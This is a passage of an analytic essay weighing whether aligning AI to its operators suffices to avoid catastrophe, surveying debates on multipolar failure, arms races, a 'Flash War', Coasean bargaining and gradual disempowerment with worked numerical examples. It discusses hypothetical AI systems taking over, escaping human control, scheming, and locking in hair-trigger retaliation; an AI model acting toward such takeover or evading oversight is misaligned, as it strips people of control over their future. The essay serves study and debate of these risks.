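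They also still disagreed about which coordination work was worth doing. Christiano thought reasonably aligned AI systems would face much the same coordination problems as people do. He generally preferred improving coordination among existing people and institutions over research on multi-agent reinforcement learning or computational social choice. Critch thought Christiano might be underestimating how much technical work could help those people and institutions. His example was the blockchain, which lets people make agreements that run automatically and that others can inspect, though he didn't claim it would save the world.

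Shah guessed that a technical researcher at the time would do slightly more good working on intent alignment, but he thought the researcher's own interest in the subject mattered more. He later said Critch had convinced him that which was better wasn't especially important. Critch complained that when he said alignment wasn't the most valuable thing for the next researcher to work on, people heard him telling them not to work on it. Christiano replied that the two statements were pretty similar, and that he wasn't really claiming alignment was the most important thing to work on either.

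## The strongest claims made for aligned AI as adviser and bargainer

Christiano claimed only that intent alignment would have prevented the disaster in the Production Web story. Carl Shulman, who researches the long-run effects of advanced AI, went further in the same 2021 thread, writing that reasonably effective one-to-one alignment seemed to "eliminate a supermajority of the risk". A supermajority usually means at least two-thirds, so he came close to stating the risk-share claim outright.

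He didn't ask for perfect alignment. He had in mind AI that tries to help you and doesn't lie to you or murder you.

### Warnings that leaders would act on

Shulman began with who holds power. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, together about 42% of a world total above $130 trillion. Their combined share was probably higher, because his world total seems to be adjusted for local prices while his figure for China isn't. He thought the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated.

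From there the argument has four steps.

1. Aligned advisers are honest with the leaders they serve, and they forecast well enough to see a disaster coming.
2. They tell those leaders that a conflict, or a country that lets AI go unregulated, is likely to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves.
3. The leaders want to live, so they act on the warning.
4. They are able to act. At home, AI helps each government stop any company or product that tries to overthrow it. Abroad, a handful of powers can force a slowdown, and they are few enough to strike a bargain and rich enough to pay for safety while staying ahead of everyone else.

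Shulman pointed out that great powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons far less serious than extinction, and that they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. He thought they would treat a threat from AI more like nuclear war than like climate change, where a government's sacrifices mostly benefit other people.

This is a good answer to the Production Web. A government can order a thousand boards to stop using up the oxygen even if they can't agree among themselves to stop. The two hauliers don't need to trust each other about brakes if an inspector can take their lorries off the road.

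Critch's story of a power-seeking subculture was partly a reply to Shulman, since the changes it describes are too subtle to alarm the leaders. But a very capable adviser watching for such changes may easily spot them even if a busy president wouldn't, so the story works only if the advisers also miss them or the leaders ignore their warnings.

In a later interview, Shulman used COVID-19 vaccines as an example of why leaders might listen to AI advisers. Some European countries haggled over the price and got less vaccine early on, and he said they lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they "saved". A credible AI adviser could have told them they would regret it. Politicians could also have cited the advice in public to deflect blame for a controversial decision.

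The vaccine example supports the claim that better advice would prevent some expensive mistakes. It is weaker evidence about races between countries, because a country that paid more for vaccines would have gained regardless of what its neighbours did. In an arms race, by contrast, a leader who fully understands the danger can still do better by racing.

Suppose two leaders each value the present peace at 60, dominating the world at 100, being dominated at 20 and death at 0. If one or both countries race to build more powerful AI, there is a 10% chance that everyone dies, and both advisers say so. If everyone survives, a country that raced alone will dominate, while if both raced, each has an even chance of dominating. The table gives the average value of each choice to the leader who makes it.

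| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 60 | 18 |
| Race | 90 | 54 |

Each leader does better by racing whatever the rival does, so both race and get 54 instead of 60. Honest and accurate advice doesn't change this. If the advisers put the risk of death above 40%, racing while the rival holds back would be worth less than peace, and each leader would hold back if sure that the other would too. At lower risks, the leaders need an agreement they can enforce. Shulman's argument is therefore strongest against nearly certain disasters, like the one in the Production Web, and weaker against gambles that a confident leader might take.

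He accepted this. He wrote that even with aligned advisers on both sides, the United States and China "might well wreck the world" by knowingly accepting enormous risks, although he thought they "likely wouldn't". His view is therefore incompatible with the guarantee claim, but for this rivalry it amounts to the default claim on the extinction standard.

Another commenter was more optimistic about warnings. He thought it unrealistic to expect countries to deploy powerful AI after a series of worsening accidents, and compared that scenario to an alternate 1950s in which the superpowers used nuclear weapons in every war where they might help. He also argued that the many nuclear near misses since then suggest a strong pressure away from the worst outcome. This argument has some force, because if each of ten near misses had had an even chance of ending in war, the chance of avoiding war all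 ten times would have been only about one in a thousand. But if any of them had ended in nuclear war, few people would have been left to draw the opposite lesson.

### Critch's 10% and 3%

Critch asked Shulman whether he meant that American and Chinese cultures wouldn't race to the bottom on control of their AI, and asked for a percentage. Shulman didn't give one. Critch himself put at least a 10% chance on a scenario this century in which two or more cultures gradually give up control over their technology and let its economic activity become less safe, until humans go extinct against their will. He put at most about 3% on a "unipolar" takeover, in which a single power takes over the world.

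He said both numbers had fallen significantly over about three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pressing to regulate technology companies.

Critch's 10% and 3% can't be read as the risks from failed coordination and failed alignment respectively, because the figures are split by the number of powers involved, not by whether AI obeyed its operators. As Shulman's reply shows, a disaster can involve many countries and still come from ordinary misalignment. One developer might release rogue systems that beat everyone else's because it skipped the "alignment tax", the extra cost of making AI safe. Or a flaw in one leading company's software might spread to everything built on it.

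As an invented example, suppose misaligned systems cause 8 of the 10 points and 2 of the other 3. By simple subtraction, solving alignment then removes 10 of the 13 points, or 77%, and Shulman is right about the supermajority. If misaligned systems instead cause only 3 of the 10, and still 2 of the other 3, solving alignment removes 5 of the 13, or 38%. Both results are compatible with everything Critch said about his numbers.

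It is also not certain which risk Shulman meant. His sentence about a supermajority comes just after a passage on a "robot rebellion" involving software from several companies or countries. If he meant only the risk of rebellion, the claim is much less striking, because AI trying to help you doesn't rebel. But he was answering an estimate of human extinction, so the broader reading seems more likely.

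He agreed with Kosoy and Christiano that Critch's stories were hard to fit with the idea that alignment work does far less good than research on cooperative AI. He was also sceptical of technical work on multi-agent reinforcement learning, partly because aligned systems could do it once they were smart enough. He also thought the more important coordination problems came earlier, between the humans still developing the AI. If those humans fail to coordinate, the world may never get the honest advisers that the rest of his argument depends on.

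### How few is few enough?

Shulman said that bargaining might fail if AI let tiny firms and countries match the superpowers, in AI or in weapons of mass destruction, before the superpowers could prevent it. A bargain among a few governments would then leave out people who could end the world.

A later forum post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, reaches a similar view from a more worried starting point. Its author thinks people can probably align AI to one person's intentions, but isn't sure about continuing to help with that project before working out what would happen next. After reading the replies, the author concluded that humanity could survive if there were only a handful of superintelligent systems, all controlled by a few governments, but didn't expect this to last indefinitely and saw no workable solution in the comments.

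The risk of catastrophe grows with both the number of controllers and the length of time. Suppose each controller has a 0.1% chance per year of starting a catastrophe, independently of the others. Five controllers would have about a 78% chance of getting through 50 years without one. A hundred controllers would have less than a 1% chance, and even the original five would have only about an 8% chance of getting through 500 years. Good advice ought to lower the yearly risk, and a lasting treaty might lower it much further. Without some such decline, keeping the group small only delays the likely catastrophe.

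### A war that nobody meant to risk

Shulman's concession was about leaders who knowingly take large risks. A commenter replied with a case, adapted from a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, in which nobody knows how large the risk is.

In Critch's original "Flash War", two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons. To deter an attack, each sets its system to retaliate with all-out annihilation if it detects one. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, people watch the monitors and have public orders to retaliate, and a false alarm has the same result. Critch accepted that one could call this an accident and that more reliable detectors would help. But he thought the habit of deterring major threats with major threats was also an essential cause, along with distrust and the lack of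 any way to de-escalate.

The commenter changed the story so that the systems were mostly intent-aligned. Leaders hand military decisions to AI because they mistakenly believe it is extremely competent at them. The systems make hair-trigger commitments to retaliate, tell their leaders about them, and persuade the leaders in good faith that this is the best strategy and won't lead to an existential catastrophe. Something then triggers the commitments. The fighting moves too fast for people to step in, or people decide their best chance is to leave the AI in charge. Each system remains unsure how far the other side will go, and they fight until humanity is extinct or can't recover.

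Everyone in this story is trying to do the right thing for their own side. Like Christiano's assistant that buys the wrong fruit, the systems make a mistake while trying to help, but nobody can undo theirs. If the systems count as intent-aligned, the story refutes the guarantee claim on the extinction standard.

Shulman mainly doubted that anyone would need or choose to hand over so much, irreversibly, to such incompetent systems. He expected an AI powerful enough to launch nuclear weapons without human direction "to not be awful at forecasting that risk". Bargaining could still fail and destroy both sides, but he thought the result shouldn't be very surprising on average, because the AI should have been giving its leaders calibrated forecasts, in which events called 10% likely happen about 10% of the time.

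The commenter was less sure. Leaders might see the systems outperform people in many other fields and wrongly assume they would do the same in a nuclear crisis. Competition might push leaders to deploy the systems before checking that assumption. Governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Once a war has started, leaders might not take back control even if they can, because they think the AI fights better than they do or fear that interfering will lose the war.

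He added that if leaders did judge their systems correctly, it might be because of earlier research on cooperation between AIs. That research could produce realistic simulations of crises, tools for inspecting how one system reasons about another, and agreed norms for settling conflicts. Shulman's argument would then depend on earlier work of the kind he expected aligned AI to do later.

Shulman is probably right about a very capable adviser that has good evidence about wars like this one. But an excellent record on harvests and elections is weak evidence of how well an adviser would judge a war between automated arsenals, because nobody has seen one. An honest system might say that it doesn't know, but honesty alone won't correct the commenter's system, because it is unaware of its own ignorance.

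### Conflicts that loyal systems could still start

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) examined such cases more systematically. They concentrated on conflict that the AI's overseers don't want. If the overseers do want a war, better-designed AI won't do much to prevent it, and the task is to change their motives.

Their introduction, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes several ways that intent-aligned systems could still start an unwanted conflict. The systems might unintentionally corrupt what people want. A catastrophe might leave the overseers unable to stop systems that have misunderstood them. Or developers might lock in designs that can't solve "informational and commitment problems", which are ordinary reasons two countries fight even when a settlement would leave both better off.

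A commitment problem arises when one side can't make a believable promise, such as not to use its growing strength next year. An informational problem arises when one side can't find out how strong or determined the other is. Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 20. If their chances are even, each expects 30 from fighting, so both would accept any split that gives each more than 30. But there is a 10% chance that A has a secret weapon and would win 70% of the time. With the weapon, A would expect 50 from war and refuse any smaller offer.

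B can offer A 50 and keep 50 for certain, or it can offer 30 and have a 90% chance of keeping 70. If A rejects the low offer, it fights, and B expects only 10. The low offer is worth 64 to B on average, so a loyal and perfectly calibrated adviser recommends it and accepts a 10% chance of war. A could announce its secret weapon, but a weaker A would make the same announcement. A could also let B inspect the weapon, but this might teach B how to defeat it.

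The example assumes a war that countries can survive, and Shulman could fairly reply that nobody would gamble like this if war meant extinction. Even so, it shows how accurate forecasts and sensible self-interest can leave a substantial chance of a war that both sides would give something up to avoid. Clifton and colleagues tentatively favour two research directions, one of which is how AI systems ought to bargain.

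### Could aligned AI design its own cooperation?

Kosoy thought it was plausible that such work could wait. She first restated Critch's case more carefully than he had. She supposed that every alignment method makes a system somewhat less capable. In a competitive market, uncooperative systems will then either be driven out or give up alignment to stay competitive, and this ends in catastrophe. Cooperative systems can instead make deals that let them all stay aligned. Those deals are also profitable, so companies will want cooperative AI once researchers know how to build it. Regulators would need to deal only with the few who irrationally refused.

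She thought this argument had merit but also a weakness. If we can align one system with one user, we can ask that system to design cooperative AI for us, even if it isn't cooperative itself. Uncooperative systems would also have an incentive to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance that others would do the same. So the problem of cooperation might reduce to "just" solving single-single alignment.

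If this reduction works, aligned AI can take on a large part of the coordination problem. We can test the part about incentives with the two hauliers' numbers. Each earns 10 if both hold their prices and 5 if both cut, while a firm that cuts alone earns 14 and leaves its rival with 2. Suppose a cooperative negotiator holds prices when it recognises another cooperative negotiator and otherwise cuts. It earns 10 against its own kind and 5 against the rest. An uncooperative negotiator always earns 5, because nobody holds prices for it. Becoming cooperative can't lower a negotiator's earnings and might raise them, so Kosoy is right that any chance of cooperation is enough.

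That result depends on how well cooperative negotiators can spot impostors. If they mistake an uncooperative negotiator for a cooperative one 10% of the time, becoming cooperative is profitable only when at least 7% of the others are cooperative. That threshold rises to 28% with a 30% error rate and to 75% with a 50% error rate. The first negotiator to become cooperative would lose money in all three cases. AI systems might be much easier to inspect than people, since someone could examine their code or run copies of them in tests, but a company may have good reasons not to show its negotiator to a rival.

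Kosoy herself had doubts. She called the reduction plausible and said these questions definitely needed more research. In the same thread she gave reasons why a world with many AI systems might require technical work beyond single-single alignment. Systems that serve different users might interact in a way that leaves everyone worse off than necessary, and better design might prevent it. Aligning one system with several users would require some way to balance their goals. And aligned AI might have to compete with unaligned AI that someone had already released, so making it safe couldn't make it less capable. She suspected that this requirement was impossible in its strictest form, in which case aligned AI would need a significant head start.

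The reduction also needs enough time before a crisis like the Flash War for someone to ask the first aligned systems to design cooperative ones, and for rivals to adopt the design. The 2021 exchange doesn't settle whether companies or armies would wait. Kosoy's suggestion, which she presented as a possibility, is a possible route to the default claim.

### Coase's theorem and personal negotiators

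Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, proposed a more everyday role for aligned AI in his 2025 essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*. Each person would have an AI agent that negotiates with other people's agents over side effects such as noise and pollution. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase. The Coase theorem holds that if people can bargain at no cost and the law clearly assigns rights, they will agree on the most valuable use of a resource, whoever holds the rights at the start.

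Suppose a haulage depot gains 100 a month from running lorries at night, while the hotel next door loses 150 because its guests can't sleep, so quiet nights are worth 50 more overall. If the hotel has a right to quiet, the depot would pay at most 100 for permission and the hotel would want at least 150, so the nights stay quiet. If the depot has a right to run its lorries at night, the hotel can pay it 125 a month to stop, so the nights are still quiet and both are 25 better off than with the noise.

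Now suppose lawyers and meetings would cost 60. This is more than the 50 to be gained, so nobody negotiates and the lorries run.

| Who has the right | Cost of bargaining | Result | Depot's position | Hotel's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 0 | Quiet | 0 | 0 |
| Depot | 0 | Quiet | +125 | −125 |
| Depot | 60 | Lorries run | +100 | −150 |

Krier hopes AI agents will reduce the time and expense of bargaining enough that people can reach many agreements that aren't worth the trouble today. An agent can read the contract, contact the neighbours and negotiate for hours without charging by the hour. This is a benefit of loyal AI, and it partly answers the objection that loyal systems will simply fight harder for their owners.

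But besides bargaining, Krier's proposal needs law to limit what agents may agree to, a way to enforce their agreements, and a decision about who starts with which rights. The table shows how much that last decision matters. The nights are quiet in both of the first two rows, but the hotel is 125 a month worse off when the depot starts with the right. A poor household that would suffer just as much from the noise might not have 125 to offer. Even when alignment makes each agent faithful to its owner, a court still has to decide which owner should pay.

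Easy bargaining also leaves a problem when many people share the harm. Suppose that instead of the hotel, 50 households each lose 3 a month. If each pays 2.5, the depot gets 125 and stops. A single household can refuse to pay and still enjoy the quiet, because the other 49 raise 122.5. Each household's loyal agent may well notice this, and if eleven of them act on it, the rest raise only 97.5, which is less than the depot's 100, and the lorries run. The agents could sign a contract that takes effect only if everybody pays, but then any one household could hold out for a better deal. A law that lets a majority bind the rest would solve this, but somebody with authority has to pass it.

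Paying people to stop a nuisance can also encourage them to threaten one. A depot that never wanted to run lorries at night might announce that it will, just to collect the 125. Christiano had already listed such threats among the ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, and lower bargaining costs make them easier to carry out.

The theorem is least useful for the worst outcomes. Nobody can compensate people for their own extinction, and people who haven't been born have no agents to object on their behalf. A government could forbid agents to trade in such risks, as it already forbids some contracts, but then the ban would be preventing the worst outcomes, not the bargaining. Krier's proposal supports the default claim only if law and enforcement already work well. It is more convincing for disputes over noisy lorries than for a race between two armed states that recognise no common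 court.

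## Gradual disempowerment and the replies to it

Krier's proposal depends on a government setting and enforcing fair rules. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) asks why a government would keep doing that once it no longer needed its people.

"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people to run. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that dependence goes away, and people could gradually lose their influence without any AI rebelling.

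People have some explicit ways to control the economy and the state, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because others need them. Even if no law protects drivers, a haulier who treats them badly enough will have nobody to drive the lorries. Kulveit and colleagues think AI can weaken both kinds of control. They also expect that where an economy or a state already rewards things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.

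### A state that no longer needs its people

Most modern governments get most of their revenue from taxes that depend on people's work, which gives them a selfish reason to keep people healthy and educated. Suppose a government raises 80 a year from taxes on wages and 20 from taxes on companies. A harsh policy that cuts workers' output by a tenth costs it 8. After automation, wage taxes bring in 10 and company taxes 190, so the same policy costs it 1. The government has twice the revenue and has lost most of its financial reason to avoid the policy.

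Kulveit and colleagues compare this with today's rentier states, which live on income such as oil money and depend less on what their citizens produce. Norway has remained a democracy despite its large oil income, but it was one before it found oil, and it still needs its workers.

Governments also need people to carry out their orders. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and clerks can quietly fail to enforce a cruel rule. A coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment* wrote in the paper's LessWrong discussion that bureaucracies are limited to actions that humans can think of and are willing to carry out. Automated police and clerks would remove that limit, and better intent alignment would remove it more completely, since a perfectly loyal drone never refuses its operator.

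"Gradual Disempowerment" extends the argument to the law, which could become too complicated for citizens to follow if AI systems write and apply it. Citizens could still vote, but voting gives less power to people who can't tell what their government is doing and have no other way to put pressure on it.

Changes in the economy and culture make this harder to resist. Suppose the two hauliers replace all their drivers. The drivers lose their wages and can no longer strike. The government now gets its revenue from automated firms, so it listens to them more. The firms use their profits to lobby against a tax on machines and to fund AI-made news and entertainment that presents automation as progress. Voters then accept weaker protections, and other firms replace their workers too.

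In the past, people could often use one of these systems to correct another. Workers whose wages fell could vote for redistribution, and citizens whose government ignored them could stop working. Both remedies depend on people being needed or informed, so the same change weakens both at once.

### What the authors assume about alignment

Kulveit and colleagues mostly use "alignment" to describe whether a whole economy, culture or state, rather than a single AI system, serves people's interests. They argue that society can drift away from human interests without a sudden betrayal by powerful machines, even while each AI follows the local goals it was given. Their summary states that methods of aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient".

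*Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't set out to describe a world where every system is fully intent-aligned, but it does claim that such alignment wouldn't prevent the problem. The authors' later comments vary in strength. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told LessWrong readers that the paper largely describes a long period of technological unemployment "without breakthroughs in alignment and cooperation". In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's essay about the paper, *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the authors confirmed the stronger claim that even fully aligned personal AI representatives might fail to prevent disempowerment. Mowshowitz, who supports the thesis, explicitly assumed that developers had solved alignment "to a given user and developer", and still thought people were unlikely to survive for long after losing control.

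"Gradual Disempowerment" doesn't name anyone who thinks alignment is enough. It opposes a common view about the speed of disempowerment, contrasting its scenario with the abrupt takeovers that AI safety researchers usually discuss. It cites Christiano, but for the claim that sudden disempowerment is unlikely. A commenter objected that this citation was inaccurate, because the cited post includes a scenario of sudden disempowerment.

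In the comments, Duvenaud came closer to describing a common assumption. He had spent two years asking people at the major AI companies, including founders, what a good future after advanced AI would look like. He had heard little more of a plan than "we'll solve alignment while avoiding an arms race". This is one person's account of private conversations, and the plan he describes includes some coordination as well as alignment.

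### Would people with aligned AI let it happen?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave the main reply in the LessWrong discussion. He doubted that this failure was plausible if developers had solved single-single alignment at little extra cost, and he linked to what Kosoy and Christiano had told Critch in 2021. He argued that people would ask their AI systems where different forms of government were likely to lead, and would choose something else if the answer was total human disempowerment.

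Greenblatt expected shareholders, board members and officials to want to keep their own power and to act on that. If each of them has good advice, selfishness is enough to keep some humans in charge. His argument therefore doesn't need coordination, unlike Shulman's argument about a bargain between great powers. Greenblatt conceded that a general scramble for power could, in principle, do so much damage that everyone ended up with almost nothing and something non-human took over. But he didn't find that very plausible, and he didn't think the paper made the case for it.

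Greenblatt therefore denies that the mechanism would lead to a total loss of human control once AI is aligned. But he thinks power might become extremely unequal and the biosphere might mostly be destroyed. He also finds it plausible that more than half of humanity would die in conflicts during the transition, even without misalignment. If a good outcome has to meet a demanding standard, his view is very far from the claim that alignment produces one by default.

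One of the paper's authors said Greenblatt had raised "an obvious objection that we didn't directly address". Duvenaud agreed there was a chance that aligning AI with its designers' intentions would be enough. He thought the main question was how much people would have to give up to coordinate. If it was little, they might be fine, but if it was a lot, they might walk into a trap "with eyes wide open", like the two leaders in the earlier example who knowingly race.

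Duvenaud described a government that deploys a slightly superhuman AI. Some officials want it to put world peace first and others want it to favour domestic interests, so they give it a muddled mix of instructions. Factions then compete to edit those instructions until the AI mainly serves the growth of one part of the power structure, and everyone else is permanently marginalised. Greenblatt agreed that an AI aligned to a target seriously at odds with humanity could cause an existential problem. Duvenaud's example is multi/single delegation in Critch and Krueger's terms, and it is hard to say whether the AI is intent-aligned, because its operators never agreed on what they wanted.

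Kulveit argued instead that Greenblatt overestimated how much individuals control institutions. Organisations develop and deploy most AI, and he thought even chief executives and prime ministers often end up serving the institutions they lead. He asked who would be seeking this advice. He imagined an AI telling a citizen that people were indeed losing power and that the government needed massive reform. The AI would then explain that it couldn't help destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and its overseers were aligned with the government, and would offer mental health advice instead.

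The AI in the example may be perfectly aligned with its operators, so the example is a good reply to anyone who expects a world of operator-aligned AI to look after ordinary citizens. It is a weaker reply to Greenblatt, whose argument requires only that some powerful people get honest advice. He didn't believe that organisations would delude the very powerful people running them before those people asked for such advice.

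### Advice that people don't want to hear

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued both sides. His optimistic argument was much like Greenblatt's. His pessimistic argument, which he called a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", was that an AI built to satisfy unwise people's preferences won't produce wisdom that those people lack.

Byrnes thought Christiano was wrong in 2021 to treat a person's death or misery as proof that their AI was misaligned, because people's preferences conflict. Suppose the board of a haulage company wants the firm to survive for fifty years but also wants to avoid upsetting arguments. If the AI respects the second wish, the firm may fail, even though the AI followed the board's preferences as well as anyone could.

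Developers could build an AI that gave more weight to what people would want after careful reflection, which is how Christiano had explained his own view to Dai in 2019. Byrnes thought this might work, but the wisdom would then come from the developers. The AI would change people's minds by design, while corrigible AI was meant to leave people in charge. Byrnes didn't choose a side.

Another commenter used Christiano's strategy-stealing argument to suggest that foolish people would do only limited damage. If just 1% of humans listen to their AI, humanity might lose 99% of its influence over the future, but the 1% would keep theirs. Byrnes replied that some problems need nearly everyone to act wisely. If half of the relevant decision-makers let their AI systems negotiate a treaty on AI oversight and the other half think the idea is stupid, the race continues. Both points can be true, since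 a wise minority may keep its share of influence and still be unable to stop the race.

### The price of staying in charge

David Krueger, who co-wrote both ARCHES (with Critch) and *Gradual Disempowerment*, offered Greenblatt a simple model with two groups, each with an AI that does what the group asks. Group A asks its AI to make the group as powerful as possible within a week. Group B asks for the same thing on condition that its humans are certain to stay in charge. The group with more power at the end of the week survives. Krueger predicted that A would survive but that its humans would no longer be in power.

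Greenblatt objected to the assumption that only one group could survive. He preferred to imagine two companies, one ahead of the other by a random lead of up to three months, and to ask how much less power the more careful company could expect to end up with. He thought the disagreement was about whether staying in control creates a one-time disadvantage or a permanent one.

In an invented example, A's resources double every month. If B starts a month late and then grows just as fast, it always has half as much as A, or a third of their combined total. If B instead starts with as much as A but ends each month with 5% less than it would have had at A's pace, its share of the total keeps shrinking and eventually falls far below a third.

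| Cost of keeping humans in charge | B's share of the total after 1 year | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| One month's delay, once | 33% | 33% |
| 5% lower growth factor every month | 35% | 4% |

The permanent penalty looks slightly better than the single delay after a year but is ruinous after five. Krueger expected people to keep finding ways to gain performance by giving up safety, partly because checking that a system is safe would keep taking a lot of resources. Greenblatt thought a single delay might be enough to produce a lasting solution. Neither gave evidence about the size of the penalty, so their exchange clarifies their disagreement but doesn't settle it.

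Krueger also described an intent-aligned system that tells its owners it can build a successor. The successor has only a 90% chance of being aligned, but if it is, they will win. The owners may well accept. If they accept five such offers in a row, the chance that every successor is aligned falls to 59%. This is like the unaligned successor in Christiano's 2018 post, except that the owners knowingly take the risk.

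### Which humans lose?

Fabien Roger, another critic, accepted that society's care for people probably depends on their work and thought. But he thought the likely result was a dictator, a few rich shareholders or plainly misaligned AI taking control. He couldn't see how the shareholders would lose their purchasing power too. He also asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built monuments to AI. He wanted a simple story in which each step was plausible and no human ended up with the power.

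Roger thought the scenario was less likely as long as the world kept three properties, including that AI systems had no rights of their own and that no global war broke out. Raymond Douglas, one of the authors, mostly agreed that these properties mattered, but he could picture serious disempowerment even if none of them fully broke down. He expected the limits on AI rights to weaken first. He also said he was interested in gradual disempowerment in large part because it could make a takeover more likely, and he admitted that the paper hadn't developed this connection very far.

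*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the economic case in more detail. It argues that people will stop earning wages, but a small fraction of them will own the companies and machines, and superhuman AI can invest the income for them. Even if AI systems earn wages, it suggests taxing that income at more than 50%. For example, if AI systems earn 600 of a total income of 1,000, a 50% tax leaves humans with 700. The people with most of the money would also decide what culture was worth producing. The author expects economic power to become concentrated among a few humans but doesn't expect humanity as a whole to lose it.

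This is a good answer for the owners of capital. Everyone else depends on the tax, and so on the state continuing to collect it for their benefit, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt it will. The owners might not be entirely safe either. One commenter pointed to arguments that people struggle to keep their share of capital while technology transforms the economy.

Whether anyone starves depends on similar assumptions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path in which people lose their jobs to AI and can no longer afford to survive. Greenblatt put the cost of feeding everyone at around 1% of world output, which would fall to about 0.01% after hundredfold growth. A commenter answered that keeping people as comfortable as they are now would take more like 100% of today's output. After the same growth, that would be 1%. Whoever controls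 the economy could easily afford to keep everyone alive, but nobody else could make them do it.

Critics also disagree about whether such a future would be a catastrophe. One commenter under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* said the outcome might not be existential even if a billionaire killed almost everyone, provided he kept control of his AI and lived a very rich life. Another reader found this disgusting. Killing almost everyone is surely comparable to extinction, so the first commenter's position is very hard to defend.

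In a comment on Kulveit's Effective Altruism Forum post announcing the paper, Matthew Barnett questioned whether peaceful disempowerment would be bad at all. He compared it to the decline of the aristocracy during the industrial revolution, which most people don't regret. So he accepts that people may lose power but disputes how much keeping it matters. The comparison is less reassuring if the new rulers don't care about people, because the aristocrats lost power to other humans, who mostly let them live comfortably.

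A few readers thought the systems in the scenario must be misaligned. One found it very plausible that current training methods would produce AI that only seemed aligned, and that people would then lose influence as the paper describes. He believed that alignment in Greenblatt's sense would prevent this. Another argued that the final step, in which machines stop providing for people, requires an ordinary alignment failure. These objections resemble Christiano's reply to the Production Web. They are strongest if "aligned" means aligned with everyone, because a machine aligned only with its owner would still be aligned if it let strangers starve on the owner's orders.

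### Attempts to model the process

Researchers began to model parts of this process in 2026. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines how using AI assistants can disempower people in particular situations, which it distinguishes from simply deferring to a machine. The researchers expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI. If these teams are more efficient but produce work that reflects human values less well, important parts of the economy and culture could drift away from those values while humans still have jobs.

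*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models the loss of skill. It assumes that learning requires practice and some existing ability, and that people forget what they don't use. In the model, skills hold up until AI capability reaches about 0.85 on its scale, then collapse and are hard to recover. Doing 20% of tasks without AI preserves most human capability in the model. The paper also cites a study of doctors who used AI for 12 weeks to help find growths during colonoscopies. Their detection rate was 21% lower when the AI was taken away. This supports the idea that skills can fade, but a study of one medical task can't confirm a threshold for a whole society. People could also keep their skills and still lose political influence.

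A model in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) is more relevant to Greenblatt's reply. It measures disempowerment as what a person could have achieved alone at the start, minus what they can expect if they continue with an AI adviser. Suppose a person could have achieved 60 alone and at first can expect 80 with advice. The index is −20, so the adviser helps. If the adviser's influence later lowers that expectation to 50, the index rises to +10.

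Under the model's assumptions, people's goals stay the same, but growing influence reduces what they can secure for themselves, whatever the adviser tells them. A benevolent adviser can make up for this, so the model doesn't refute Greenblatt. But it suggests that people should worry about whether they could still act if the advice became worse.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and that states would still need people if progress stopped before AI could replace most workers and soldiers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment in military settings, and for ways to detect a loss of control that people might otherwise not notice until they had already given up their authority.

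*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows that people can depend on AI without losing power. It also distinguishes losing influence from losing every realistic way to regain it, and counts disempowerment as permanent only if both happen. This distinction matters because Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence effectively irreversible, but none of these models estimates how likely it is to become irreversible.

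### What the thesis would refute

If people can lose control while every AI does what its operator wants, the guarantee claim is false on the control standard. Krueger's example of two groups shows this in principle. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that this loss of control could plausibly lead to extinction, which would make the guarantee claim false on the least demanding standard too.

The default claim fails only if gradual disempowerment is likely even with aligned systems. Mowshowitz thinks it is, since he calls it the baseline scenario. Kulveit and colleagues claim the risk is substantial but don't give a probability, so someone who accepts their argument should be less confident in the default claim but need not reject it.

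The risk-share claim depends on how large this danger is compared with misalignment. One LessWrong commenter gave about a 40% chance to something like gradual disempowerment, extreme concentration of power or the loss of democracy, and about 10% to a direct takeover by scheming AI after people had taken precautions. If these outcomes don't overlap and alignment prevents only the takeover, then solving alignment removes only 20% of the total risk, and the risk-share claim is false. But much of his 40% may be dictatorship, which wouldn't count under the extinction standard.

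The priority claim could still be true despite all of this. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, which could mean that the problem is neglected or that it is hopeless.

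## Whom the critics named, and what surveys and research priorities show

Many people have argued that alignment isn't enough, but few of them name anyone who thinks it is. Critch pointed to two websites without quoting a post, and Kulveit and colleagues named nobody.

Some of the complaints are about vocabulary. In *AI alignment*, a page of public notes from 2023, Matuschak objects that people often use "alignment" interchangeably with "AI safety", or as the name for the solution to AI risk. He uses the word for a system that does what its operator would intend, and he thinks such a system "still poses terrible risk". David Krueger argued in a note the same year that alignment isn't the same as existential safety. But people who blur these terms may just be using "alignment" broadly, like the bloggers Critch complained about.

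In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding writes that he sometimes got the impression that people move too quickly from the premise that AI will dominate the future to the conclusion that they should do technical safety research on AI that becomes powerful very rapidly. He was careful not to call this view the most common one, or even unreasonable. It is a form of the priority claim, and somebody could hold it while expecting the future to go badly.

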